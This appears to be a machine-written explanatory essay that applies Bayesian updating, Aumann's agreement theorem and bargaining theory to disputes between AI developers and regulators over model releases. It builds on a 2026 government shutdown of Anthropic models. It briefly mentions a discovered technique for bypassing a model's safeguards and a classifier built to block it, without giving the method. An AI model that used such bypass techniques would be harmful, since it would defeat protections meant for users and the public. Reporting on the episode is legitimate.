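# Optimism and conflict over whether AI systems are safe to deploy

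## What do developers and overseers disagree about when they dispute a release?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier, and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

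In a release dispute, the company that built an AI system (the developer) and an outside body, usually a government or a regulator (the overseer), disagree about whether, when and to whom the developer may release the system. Both may be competent and honest and still assign different probabilities to the system being safe. The dispute may lead to a restricted release, a delay or open conflict. Bargaining theory, the theory of rational disagreement and economic models of regulatory approval each explain part of the outcome.

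### What each side can do

The developer can keep the system in-house, offer it to a few partners, sell public access through its own servers, or publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then copy and alter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) ranks these choices by exposure, setting the harm that a model adds under ordinary public access at 1. Access for selected users scores below 1, and open weights can score above 1 because users can remove the safety layers.

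American law is unsettled on what an overseer can do. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may volunteer to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order may not be read as creating a mandatory licence. President Trump signed it on 2 June, and ten days later his administration used export controls against Fable. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system, meaning one that exists in practice but not in law. In October the administration had still not published the framework, so even which models it covers was unclear. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, describes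 several bills in Congress that would require evaluations before deployment or allow dangerous systems to be suspended. None had become law when he wrote, though California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

A dispute can end in several outcomes between full release and a ban. The developer can delay the launch or restrict access. OpenAI did both with GPT-5.6 at the government's request, putting off the full public launch and giving access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The developer can also add safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the disputed technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.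 In a staged release, the developer starts with a limited release, and wider release depends on what the developer and the overseer learn from it.

### A numerical example

Suppose a system is either safe, meaning that its release would not cause the serious harm at issue, or unsafe, although real systems are safe in degrees. If a safe system is released, the developer and the overseer each gain 100, in arbitrary units. If an unsafe one is released, the developer loses 400 through liability, lost customers and damaged reputation. The overseer loses 1,900 because it counts the harm to the public. If the system is not released, both get 0.

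Let *p* be the probability that a party gives to the system being safe. The developer's expected value from release, meaning the average of the two payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is

100*p* − 400(1 − *p*).

The developer's expected value from release is 100*p* − 400(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the system is safe. This is zero at *p* = 400/500 = 0.80. The overseer's expected value is 100*p* − 1,900(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 1,900/2,000 = 0.95. These are the release thresholds, above which each party prefers release to no release. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so a party with more to lose needs more assurance. In odds, the developer needs 4 to 1 in favour of safety and the overseer 19 to 1.

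Now suppose the developer believes the system is safe with probability 0.98, and the overseer believes it is safe with probability 0.90. The developer expects 98 − 8 = 90 from release and the overseer expects 90 − 190 = −100, so they disagree about release even though both calculated correctly.

Agreeing on the probability that the system is safe would not always settle the dispute. If the overseer held the developer's belief of 0.98, it would expect 98 − 38 = 60 and would approve the release. But if the developer held the overseer's belief of 0.90, it would still expect a gain of 50 and want to release, while the overseer would still expect to lose 100 and oppose it.

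| Developer's belief | Overseer's belief | Developer expects | Overseer expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | +90 | −100 | Clash |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | +90 | +60 | Both favour release |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | +50 | −100 | Clash, from stakes alone |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −25 | −400 | Both hold back |

Any shared belief between 0.80 and 0.95 gives the same clash as the third row. In the economics preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find the same pattern in a fuller model, where a developer sells an algorithm to *N* households and each sale does a little harm to everyone. The developer weighs only its own exposure to that harm, χ, which equals 1 if the developer suffers as much as a single household. A planner acting for society weighs the harm to all the households and to the developer, *N* + χ. Both release the algorithm when the expected harm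 is very small and withdraw it when the expected harm is very large, but in between the developer releases it and the planner would not. The example in the table is a mild case, because with thousands or millions of households the gap in stakes is far wider than 400 against 1,900.

### Three sources of the same quarrel

A reader cannot tell from the numbers alone how the parties arrived at beliefs of 0.98 and 0.90. A party's prior is the probability it gives to the system being safe before it sees a given piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives after taking that evidence into account. The posterior from one test is the prior for the next.

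Suppose both sides start at 0.90 and the developer then runs a test behind closed doors. A safe system always passes. An unsafe one passes 18 times in 100, which is the test's false-pass rate. The system passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the developer a posterior of

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.18) = 0.98.

The overseer has not heard of the test and stays at 0.90. The test result is private information, which is evidence that only one party has. In this example the two sides have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, so the whole gap between them comes from the unshared result.

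The same two numbers can also arise when both sides watch the test but start from different priors. Suppose the developer starts at 0.90 and the overseer at 0.62, perhaps because earlier systems of this type disappointed the overseer. The pass then raises the developer's estimate to 0.98 and the overseer's to 0.90. Neither side has hidden anything, but an observer who hears only "0.98" and "0.90" cannot tell this case from the previous one. Guerreiro and colleagues build their model on differences of this sort, which they attribute to "honest disagreement under uncertainty" and treat as fixed in advance. Theorists are divided on whether two fully rational parties can start from different priors at all.

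Stakes are the remaining source, and the third row of the table isolates them. They require no difference of belief whatever.

The developer has the model and the test logs, but the government sometimes has information that the developer lacks. In June 2026, officials had a report from Amazon researchers about Fable. Anthropic complained on the day of the order that the letter gave no specifics and that the company had so far heard only verbal evidence.

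### Why the source decides the remedy

If the two sides disagree because the developer has information the overseer lacks, sharing it ends the dispute, provided the overseer can trust it. Once the developer shares the test result, the overseer's probability that the system is safe rises from 0.90 to 0.98, which is above its threshold of 0.95, so it approves the release.

Disclosure doesn't help when the priors differ, because the overseer in the example has already seen the test and taken it into account. Only new evidence can help. At 0.90 the overseer's odds are 9 to 1, and it needs 19 to 1, so the new evidence must multiply its odds by about 2.1. Even a respectable-looking test may not do that. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result on 520 test prompts favours a harmful-answer rate of one in 2,000 prompts over one in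 1,000. The factor is only about 1.3. If the lower rate counts as safe, 520 harmless answers in a row move the overseer from 0.90 to 0.92, and it still refuses.

When the two sides disagree because their stakes differ, evidence helps only if it moves their shared belief below 0.80 or above 0.95. Changing what the developer stands to lose is a more direct remedy. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a developer who shares society's beliefs will choose what is best for society if it must pay for all the harm it does. In the example, liability raises the developer's loss from 400 to 1,900 and its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, so at a shared belief of 0.90 both sides now hold back.

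That remedy fails in the original dispute, however. A developer who puts the probability of safety at 0.98 and faces a loss of 1,900 still expects to gain 60, because it thinks the loss is unlikely. It therefore still releases the system, over the objection of an overseer who puts the probability at 0.90. Guerreiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms, and it is their main reason for preferring compulsory trials followed by approval to taxes on harm. Their result assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society.

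Restricted access and added safeguards change the payoffs of release, so they can help whatever the source of the dispute, but they must cut harm by a larger proportion than benefit. If a limited release halves both, the overseer at 0.90 expects −50 instead of −100 and still refuses, because its threshold remains 0.95 when gain and loss shrink by the same proportion. If the limited release instead keeps half the benefit and only a fifth of the harm, the overseer expects 45 − 38 = 7 and can accept. The developer then expects about 47, which is less than the 90 it expected from full release but more than the zero it gets if the overseer blocks the system. One way to reach a ratio like this is to choose partners who gain a lot from a model and are unlikely to misuse it, such as firms that defend computer networks.

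Outside the model, belief and stakes are harder to separate. The overseer's 1,900 is itself an estimate, and two parties who care equally about the public may disagree about how bad an accident would be. Anterola and colleagues' model of cyber risk starts from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the harm in the example were uncertain in the same proportion, the overseer's loss could range from 380 to 3,800 and its threshold from 0.79 to 0.97. At the low end, the dispute would disappear. An apparent conflict of interest may therefore be a disagreement about the size of the harm, which evidence could narrow.

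The baseline matters too, because only the harm that a release adds should count. Approval bodies commonly judge a proposal against a reference point, such as the system already in use. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) builds this practice into a formal model in which each stakeholder has its own scale and its own minimum bar. Anthropic's remark that other public models could find the same flaws is an argument about the baseline. If half of the 1,900 in harm would happen without the release, the overseer's loss falls to 950 and its threshold to about 0.905, slightly above its belief of 0.90.

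Some of what the parties argued about in 2026 falls outside the example. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as CNA quotes him. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments but objected that this order followed no transparent statutory process. These complaints are about who decides and how, so agreeing on the probability that a system is safe would not resolve them.

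### What it means for each side to be rational

Individual rationality is a modest standard, whether applied to a party or to an agreement. Here, a party is individually rational if it revises its beliefs consistently as evidence arrives and then picks the option with the highest expected value by its own beliefs and payoffs. Bargaining theorists also use the term more narrowly, for an agreement that gives a party at least as much as it expects to get without one.

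A rational party can still be wrong. A developer who releases a system believing it is safe with probability 0.98 expects one such system in fifty to be unsafe, and the decision was rational even if this system is the unsafe one. A party is well calibrated if things to which it gives 90% probability happen nine times in ten. When only the developer sees the test result, both sides can be well calibrated over a long run of systems. Ninety percent of all the systems are safe, as the overseer believes, and about 98% of those that pass are safe, as the developer believes, but the overseer does not know which ones passed. When both have seen the result and only their priors differ, they give 0.98 and 0.90 to the same systems, so they cannot both be well calibrated.

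Even if the developer and the overseer each act rationally, the outcome may not be good for the two together. The central idea of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the equilibrium, a situation in which neither party can gain by changing its course of action alone. When there is private information, each party's beliefs must also fit how the other behaves. Suppose an overseer takes developers' reports at face value and approves every system whose developer reports a belief of 0.98. Any developer whose belief is above its own threshold of 0.80 wants approval, so one that privately believes 0.85 also reports 0.98. The overseer's trust then no longer fits what developers do, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a tax that rises with the developer's optimism, which gives developers an incentive to feign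 pessimism instead.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Suppose the developer releases a system over the overseer's objections, the overseer responds with an order, and after months in court they settle on a limited release they could have agreed to on the first day. Both have lost time and legal fees. A contest is a costly course of events like this one, which follows when the parties fail to agree. Each side may have had reasonable grounds to expect a better result than the compromise, even though they could not both be right.

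## Can two rational parties disagree about whether a system is safe?

Two rational parties can disagree about whether a system is safe, but only if they start from different priors or their posteriors are not common knowledge between them. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people share a prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal, even if they are based on quite different evidence. Suppose a developer and an overseer share a prior, and the developer puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.98 while the overseer puts it at 0.90. They cannot both keep those numbers once the numbers are common knowledge.

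### The agreement theorem

A fact is common knowledge between two parties if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end. If two people watch an event together and each sees the other there, the event becomes common knowledge. Aumann says their posteriors also become common knowledge if they tell each other what they are and trust each other. An overseer who suspects a developer of exaggerating can't learn what the developer believes from a stated 0.98 probability that the system is safe, so Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't apply to them.

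The proof treats information as a way of sorting the possible states of the world into groups. Each party knows which of its groups contains the true state but cannot tell the states within a group apart. Let *P* be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between the parties. *P* consists of whole groups of the developer's, and also of whole groups of the overseer's. If it is common knowledge that the developer's posterior is 0.98, the developer must hold 0.98 in every one of its groups inside *P*. Call these groups *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. For each of them,

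probability(safe and *P*ⱼ) = 0.98 × probability(*P*ⱼ).

Adding these up over all the groups gives

probability(safe and *P*) = 0.98 × probability(*P*).

So the prior probability of safety, given *P*, is 0.98. The same sum over the overseer's groups gives 0.90. A single probability cannot have two values, so the two posteriors cannot both be common knowledge.

### Reaching agreement by announcements alone

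Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of nine states, numbered 1 to 9, and is unsafe in states 3 and 4. The developer's evidence shows only which of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. The overseer's evidence shows only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. The true state is 1. The developer can narrow the state to 1, 2 or 3, one of which is unsafe, so it puts the probability that the system is unsafe at 1/3. The overseer can narrow it to 1, 2, 3 or 4, two of which are unsafe, so it puts the probability at 1/2. They now take turns announcing these probabilities and nothing else.

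| Turn | Speaker | Probability of "unsafe" | What a listener can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | 1/3 | Not 7, 8 or 9, where the developer would have announced 0 |
| 2 | Overseer | 1/2 | Not 5 or 6, where the overseer would have announced 0 |
| 3 | Developer | 1/3 | Not 4, where the developer would now be certain and announce 1 |
| 4 | Overseer | 1/3 | Nothing further: both are at 1/3 |

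The overseer learns something when the developer repeats its number, even though that number never changes. Each side already knew the other's number before anyone spoke. The overseer knew the developer was at 1/3 because the developer is at 1/3 in state 4 as well as in states 1 to 3. But the overseer could not tell whether the developer knew the overseer's number, because in state 4 the developer would have thought the overseer might be at 0. Aumann uses a similar four-state case to show that two parties can know each other's posteriors and still disagree.

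*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two parties who take turns announcing their probabilities will eventually agree if they share a prior and each one's information sorts the possibilities into finitely many groups. Agreement can take a long time, since for any number *n* there is a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting probabilities for *n* − 1 steps and agree only at step *n*. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation. The only exception is an exchange in which one party claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. An outsider who hears a developer and a regulator repeat themselves for months therefore cannot conclude that either is irrational, or that their priors differ. This also makes the theory hard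 to refute by watching real disputes.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives an upper bound of 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds for the beliefs of two ideal reasoners to come within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Coming within five percentage points with 90% probability could therefore take up to 4,000 rounds. No regulator would plan for a process that long, though many conversations would end far sooner.

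Two parties can also agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose a model has one of six equally likely weaknesses, and attackers have one of six equally likely techniques. The developer knows which weakness the model has, the overseer knows which technique the attackers have, and the system is unsafe only if the technique fits the weakness. Whatever each side has seen, it puts the probability that the system is unsafe at 1/6, so neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. If they shared the details, they would know for certain whether the system is safe.

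A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* makes the same point with two dice that may or may not show the same number. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, because with slightly uneven odds the announced probability reveals what the speaker saw. In the review's example, the probabilities range from 16.4% to 17.0%, so parties who rounded to the nearest percent would still learn almost nothing. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) shows that the order of speaking can also matter, with a case in which both parties become certain of the truth if one speaks first but stop at 1/2 if the other does.

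A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's illustration, two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each privately tosses it. Someone who sees one head in one toss puts the probability of heads next time at 2/3, and so does someone who sees three heads in four tosses. A listener who hears "2/3" therefore doesn't know how much to change their own estimate, and the two may need several more rounds of exchanging estimates to agree, which they could avoid by reporting their tosses.

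### How much the theorem assumes

Two parties rarely have perfect common knowledge of each other's beliefs, but near-common knowledge is enough for near-agreement. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit, 2025) describes a result by Monderer and Samet, later refined by Neeman, that replaces "knows" with "gives a probability of at least *p*". Each side is at least *p* sure of both posteriors, at least *p* sure that the other is, and so on. Posteriors from a common prior can then differ by at most 1 − *p*. This rules out posteriors of 0.98 and 0.90 if *p* is 0.95, but allows them if *p* is 0.90. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the idea to continuing conversations, where the two sides' beliefs end up approximately equal if each side eventually knows the other's belief approximately.

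Aumann's proof also depends on assumptions that are easier to miss. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), points out that it requires the parties to have common knowledge of what their shared prior is, that both revise it by Bayes' rule, that they revise it only on true information, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Lederman weakens each requirement in turn and finds cases where people share a prior, commonly know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In a release dispute, a developer and an overseer could share a prior without either being sure that they do. An overseer who thinks the developer may have started out too confident will discount the developer's estimate of 0.98, even if both started with the same prior.

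### Why a bet between them should fail

The same reasoning applies to deals. Suppose the developer offers the overseer a bet in which the overseer pays 6 if the system proves safe and the developer pays 94 if it proves unsafe. The developer, who puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.98, expects to gain 5.88 − 1.88 = 4. The overseer, who puts it at 0.90, expects to gain 9.4 − 5.4 = 4. Both expect to profit, although whatever one wins the other loses.

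If the developer and the overseer share a prior and disagree because of a private test, the overseer should ask why the developer wants the bet. In the private test described earlier, a safe system always passed, so a developer whose system had failed would know it was unsafe and would not offer the bet. An overseer who knows that the developer ran this test can infer from the offer that the system passed. The overseer then raises its probability that the system is safe to 0.98, at which it expects to lose 4 on the bet, so it declines.

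Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the general result, known as the no-trade theorem, in their 1982 article "Information, trade and common knowledge". Suppose traders share a prior, do not enjoy risk for its own sake and have already made every exchange that suits their needs. Then new private information cannot lead them to trade again if it is common knowledge that they all expect to gain. For a bet, the proof again uses an average. If it is common knowledge that both sides expect a gain, each side's average gain over the set *P* is positive. But both averages use the same probabilities, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so the averages must sum to zero.

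The reverse also holds in finite models. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, trace results going back to 1991 that show a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet that all parties would agree to. If the developer and the overseer would still sign the bet after each had considered the other's willingness to sign, their beliefs cannot have come from a common prior.

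The theorem does not rule out compromise, because both sides can gain by avoiding a contest even if their opinions do not differ. Bargaining theory deals with how optimism can still prevent a compromise.

### Must rational parties share a prior?

The economist John Harsanyi argued, as Aumann reports it, that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. In the earlier example of different priors, the overseer started with a lower probability because past systems had disappointed it, but those disappointments are themselves information. If the overseer described them in full and the developer accepted the account, Harsanyi would expect the gap between their probabilities to close.

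In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asks what could have caused two people's priors to differ. If the cause was experience, they had different information and may have shared a prior before it. If it was something else, it is hard to see why either should favour their own prior, since for all they know it was switched with someone else's at birth. In *Why Common Priors*, Hanson (2001) proves a formal version of this argument. If two people who reason by Bayes' rule believe that the process that gave them their priors was equally likely to have assigned them the other way round, their priors must be the same. A developer who keeps a more favourable prior than the overseer's must therefore believe that its prior came about in a different and presumably better way.

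The opposing tradition treats probabilities as personal. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) recalls that Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book shaped modern decision theory, did not deny that two reasonable people with the same evidence could differ in confidence. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that people have personal preferences but not personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each person. Morris also argues that apparently rational people often disagree in public, which they could not do if they had common priors. Aumann had conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, but he thought such disagreement could also reflect systematic errors, or people's suspicion of such errors in each other. Lederman's cases give another reply, that public disagreement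 might come from a failure of one of the theorem's other assumptions.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects to the idea of a prior stage. A prior is meant to be what a party believed before it had any information. If the model describes only the parties' present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, there was no such stage and the word "prior" has nothing to refer to. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, address this objection by restating the assumption so that it needs no earlier stage. Hellman and Pintér do something similar with bets, asking only whether present beliefs *could* have come from a common prior. These restatements answer Gul's objection about meaning, but they give no reason to think that a real developer and overseer satisfy the condition.

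Harsanyi's argument is strongest where the parties have a long shared record. Suppose the developer's prior is equivalent to having seen one unsafe system among 50, and the overseer's to having seen one among 10. Their initial probabilities that a system is safe are then 0.98 and 0.90. If they observe 1,000 comparable releases, 30 of them unsafe, the developer's estimate becomes 1 − 31/1,050 and the overseer's 1 − 31/1,010. Both are about 0.97, so their priors hardly matter. If they observe only five releases, all safe, their estimates are about 0.98 and 0.93, and the overseer's is still below its release threshold of 0.95.

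When a new technology has no accident record, judgments of its safety depend mostly on prior beliefs, and neither side can point to outcomes that show the other to be badly calibrated. Both sides must also choose what to compare the system with. A developer might use its own earlier models, while an overseer might use the early years of other hazardous technologies, and Bayes' rule does not determine which comparison is right. Different priors are easier to defend here than in motor insurance, for example. But Hanson's condition still applies, so each side must explain to the other why its own prior is more reliable. A developer that stands to profit from release may find this awkward, although whether its beliefs are biased is a separate question.

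### What one test does to two priors

If the two sides have different priors, a shared test moves both beliefs without making them equal. Suppose a test passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, and both sides accept these figures. A pass is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, so it multiplies each side's odds of safety by 9.5. The test fails 5% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones, so a failure divides each side's odds by 18.

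The developer's 0.98 probability that the system is safe is equivalent to odds of 49 to 1. A pass raises those odds to 465.5 to 1, and a failure cuts them to about 2.7 to 1. The overseer's probability of 0.90 is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, which rise to 85.5 to 1 after a pass and fall to 1 to 2 after a failure.

| | Developer | Overseer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
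| After a pass | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.01 |
| After a failure | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The developer's odds are about 5.4 times the overseer's in every row. The gap between their probabilities shrinks after a pass because both beliefs are close to 1, and it grows after a failure because both have moved towards the middle of the scale. The failed test ends the dispute even though it widens the gap to 40 points. The developer is now below its threshold of 0.80 and the overseer is far below 0.95, so both want to hold the system back. After a pass, both are above their thresholds and want to release it.

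Both sides can therefore favour the test, because each expects it to move the other's belief closer to its own. The developer thinks the system has about a 93% chance of passing, and expects the overseer's belief that the system is safe to rise on average from 0.90 to about 0.94. The overseer thinks the chance of a pass is about 87%, and expects the developer's belief to fall on average from 0.98 to about 0.96. Each side expects its own belief to stay the same on average.

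A mixed test record does less to resolve the disagreement. One pass and one failure together roughly halve each party's odds that the system is safe, leaving the developer's probability of safety at 0.96 and the overseer's at 0.83. The developer still wants to release the system, and the overseer still does not.

### When repeated evidence brings beliefs together

Repeated tests eventually bring two parties with different priors to similar beliefs if neither began at exactly 0 or 1, if each test adds independent evidence, and if both agree on how likely each result is from a safe and from an unsafe system. After two independent passes of the test above, both parties put the probability that the system is safe above 0.998. After two failures, they put it at 0.13 and 0.03, which are closer together than their estimates after one failure.

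Repeated test results are often not independent. If an unsafe system passes because the test overlooks its particular flaw, it will pass the same test every time. Later passes then add no evidence, and the overseer's confidence stays at 0.988. That is enough for release in this example, but with a weaker test it might not be.

Disagreement about what the test measures is harder to overcome. Suppose the overseer thinks the test covers the wrong behaviour, so that unsafe systems pass it 90% of the time instead of 10%. Each pass multiplies the overseer's odds that the system is safe by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. After ten independent passes, the developer is practically certain the system is safe, while the overseer's probability has risen only from 0.90 to 0.94. The overseer would need fourteen passes to reach its threshold. If it believed that unsafe systems pass even more often than safe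 ones, perhaps because their makers trained them to do well on this test, each pass would make it less confident that the system is safe and the developer more confident.

Rational parties can also disagree when they use one word for different things. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) shows that people with a common prior can agree to disagree if they interpret the same statement differently, and that the room for disagreement shrinks as their interpretations converge. In the Fable dispute, for example, the two sides could have agreed on everything the bypass technique did and still disagreed about whether it showed that the model was unsafe.

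Aaronson observes that a truly common prior would also determine how to read an ambiguous sentence and how to weigh each piece of evidence. On that view, a disagreement about what a test measures is also a difference in priors. In practice, it can be easier to narrow than a disagreement about whether the system is safe, because the parties can run the test on older systems they already agree are unsafe and count how many pass.

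## When does optimism on both sides rule out a compromise?

Optimism on both sides rules out a compromise when the two sides' expectations of a contest differ by more than their combined cost of fighting it. William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner worked out this condition for lawsuits in the early 1970s, and Steven Shavell extended it in 1982 to different rules on who pays the legal costs. The historian Geoffrey Blainey similarly traced most wars to the two sides' "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power", in a passage that Slantchev and Tarar quote in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011).

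### The bargaining range

Suppose a developer and an overseer are arguing over something worth 100, such as the right to sell a new system without restrictions. They can divide it by agreeing on a partial release, or they can enter a contest that costs each of them 15 and gives everything to the winner. The developer believes it would win with probability 0.8, so it expects 80 − 15 = 65 from the contest and will not accept less. The overseer believes the developer would win with probability only 0.4, so it expects 60 − 15 = 45 for itself and will concede at most 55. Because the developer wants at least 65, no division satisfies both.

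The bargaining range runs from the least the developer will accept to the most the overseer will concede. Let *d* be the developer's estimate of its own chance of prevailing, and *o* the overseer's estimate of that same chance. The range is empty when

(*d* − *o*) × stake > joint cost of the contest.

In the example, the left side is 40 and the right side is 30. If both sides put the developer's chance at 0.6, the range would run from 45 to 75. Its width of 30 equals what they would save by not fighting, and each point of disagreement narrows it by one point.

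Optimism can rule out a compromise even when one side expects to lose. For example, a developer that gives itself a 0.45 chance of winning wants at least 30, while an overseer that gives the developer a 0.10 chance concedes at most 25. The developer therefore turns down everything the overseer is willing to offer.

The size of the stake matters as much as the size of the disagreement. If the stake were 1,000 and the contest still cost each side 15, a gap of just over three percentage points would rule out a compromise. Compromise should therefore be harder to reach over very valuable systems, unless the cost of the contest grows with the stake. It may well, because each week off the market costs more when the product is worth more.

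Shavell's comparison of cost rules follows the same logic. If the loser paid both sides' costs, the developer would expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, and the overseer would concede at most 0.4 × 130 = 52. The shortfall grows from 10 to 22 because each side thinks the other will probably pay the costs.

### From a belief about safety to a belief about who prevails

The condition is about who will win, but the developer and the overseer in the running example disagree about whether the system is safe. To turn a belief about safety into a belief about winning, each side must estimate the developer's chance of winning if the system is safe and if it is unsafe. Its overall estimate of the developer's chance is the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability it assigns to each case.

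If the contest always uncovered the truth, a developer who puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.98 and an overseer who puts it at 0.90 would differ by only eight percentage points on the developer's chance of winning, far less than the 30 needed to rule out a deal. They would have to disagree about something besides safety to reach estimates of 0.8 and 0.4.

Suppose the contest is a court case. The developer is 98% sure that its system is safe and expects the judge to examine the evidence closely. It thinks it would win 81% of the time with a safe system and 31% with an unsafe one, so it puts its overall chance of winning at 0.98 × 0.81 + 0.02 × 0.31 = 0.80. The overseer is 90% sure that the system is safe and expects the judge to defer to officials. It thinks the developer would win 43% of the time with a safe system and 13% with an unsafe one, which gives the developer a chance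 of 0.90 × 0.43 + 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.40. If the overseer adopted the developer's view of the judge but kept its own view of the system, its estimate would rise to 0.76, so only four of the 40 percentage points between the two sides come from their disagreement about safety.

The parties to the Fable dispute had no clear precedent on what officials may order. In a case like theirs, such a precedent would do more to help both sides settle than another safety test.

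### Where the analogy with lawsuits and wars fails

In a release dispute, the value of winning depends on whether the system is safe, which is what the parties disagree about. In the running example, the developer expects 90 from a full release and the overseer expects −100. In a lawsuit over money, by contrast, one side gains what the other loses, and both count it in the same currency.

Suppose first that the contest depends on a point of law that has nothing to do with safety, and that the developer again puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while the overseer puts it at 0.4. The developer then expects 0.8 × 90 − 15 = 57 from the contest, and the overseer expects 0.4 × (−100) − 15 = −55.

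| Outcome | Developer expects | Overseer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | 57 | −55 |
| Release with 60% of the benefit and 60% of the harm | 54 | −60 |
| Release with 50% of the benefit and 20% of the harm | 47 | 7 |
| Release with 70% of the benefit and 50% of the harm | 65 | −32 |

A release that reduces benefit and harm by the same proportion works like a division of money, and both sides prefer the contest to it. The limited release with half the benefit and a fifth of the harm looked attractive when the alternative was a ban, but it now offers too little to a developer that expects to win. Both sides do prefer the release in the last row to the contest. The bargaining-range condition assumes a fixed prize, so it doesn't account for compromises that remove more harm than benefit.

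Unlike a war, a contest over safety may also produce something useful. If the judge in the earlier court case favours safe systems, a release after a court victory is less dangerous than a release without one. The overseer then expects about −1 from the contest instead of −55, so it will no longer accept the compromise in the last row. The parties would need a better one, such as a release with 70% of the benefit and 30% of the harm. That is worth about 66 to the developer and 6 to the overseer, more than the roughly 62 and −1 they expect from the court case.

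James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", which shaped the modern theory, describes two obstacles that can prevent a compromise both sides want, even when neither side is optimistic. The object in dispute may be impossible to divide, as with model weights, which a developer must either publish or withhold. Or the parties may be unable to commit themselves to keeping an agreement. A developer may refuse a staged release because it doubts that the overseer will ever approve the next stage, and the overseer may refuse because it doubts that the developer will wait.

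### Why the parties cannot just compare notes

Fearon's remaining explanation is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Because both sides lose something by fighting, there would always be a range of deals they both preferred to a fight if everyone knew each side's true chance of winning. Rational parties whose estimates differ because they have seen different evidence should therefore want to share that evidence, but each gains by exaggerating its chance of winning.

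Suppose the developer's evidence is either strong, giving it a 0.8 chance of prevailing, or weak, giving it a 0.4 chance. The contest is worth 65 to the developer with strong evidence and 25 with weak evidence. A developer with weak evidence would accept a settlement of 25, but it could get 65 by convincing the overseer that its evidence is strong. The overseer knows this, so it learns nothing from a developer's claim to have strong evidence, even when the claim is true.

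Slantchev and Tarar contrast bargaining with betting, where a person with good private information wants to hide it so that others will bet against them. In bargaining, a strong party wants to reveal its strength, but a weak party wants to look strong too. A strong party can make itself believed by doing something that would be too risky for a party with weak evidence, such as announcing a launch date that would be embarrassing to withdraw. Slantchev and Tarar call this costly signalling and describe it as one way optimism leads to conflict, because two sides trying to look determined can commit themselves to a fight neither wanted.

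### Fey and Ramsay's objection

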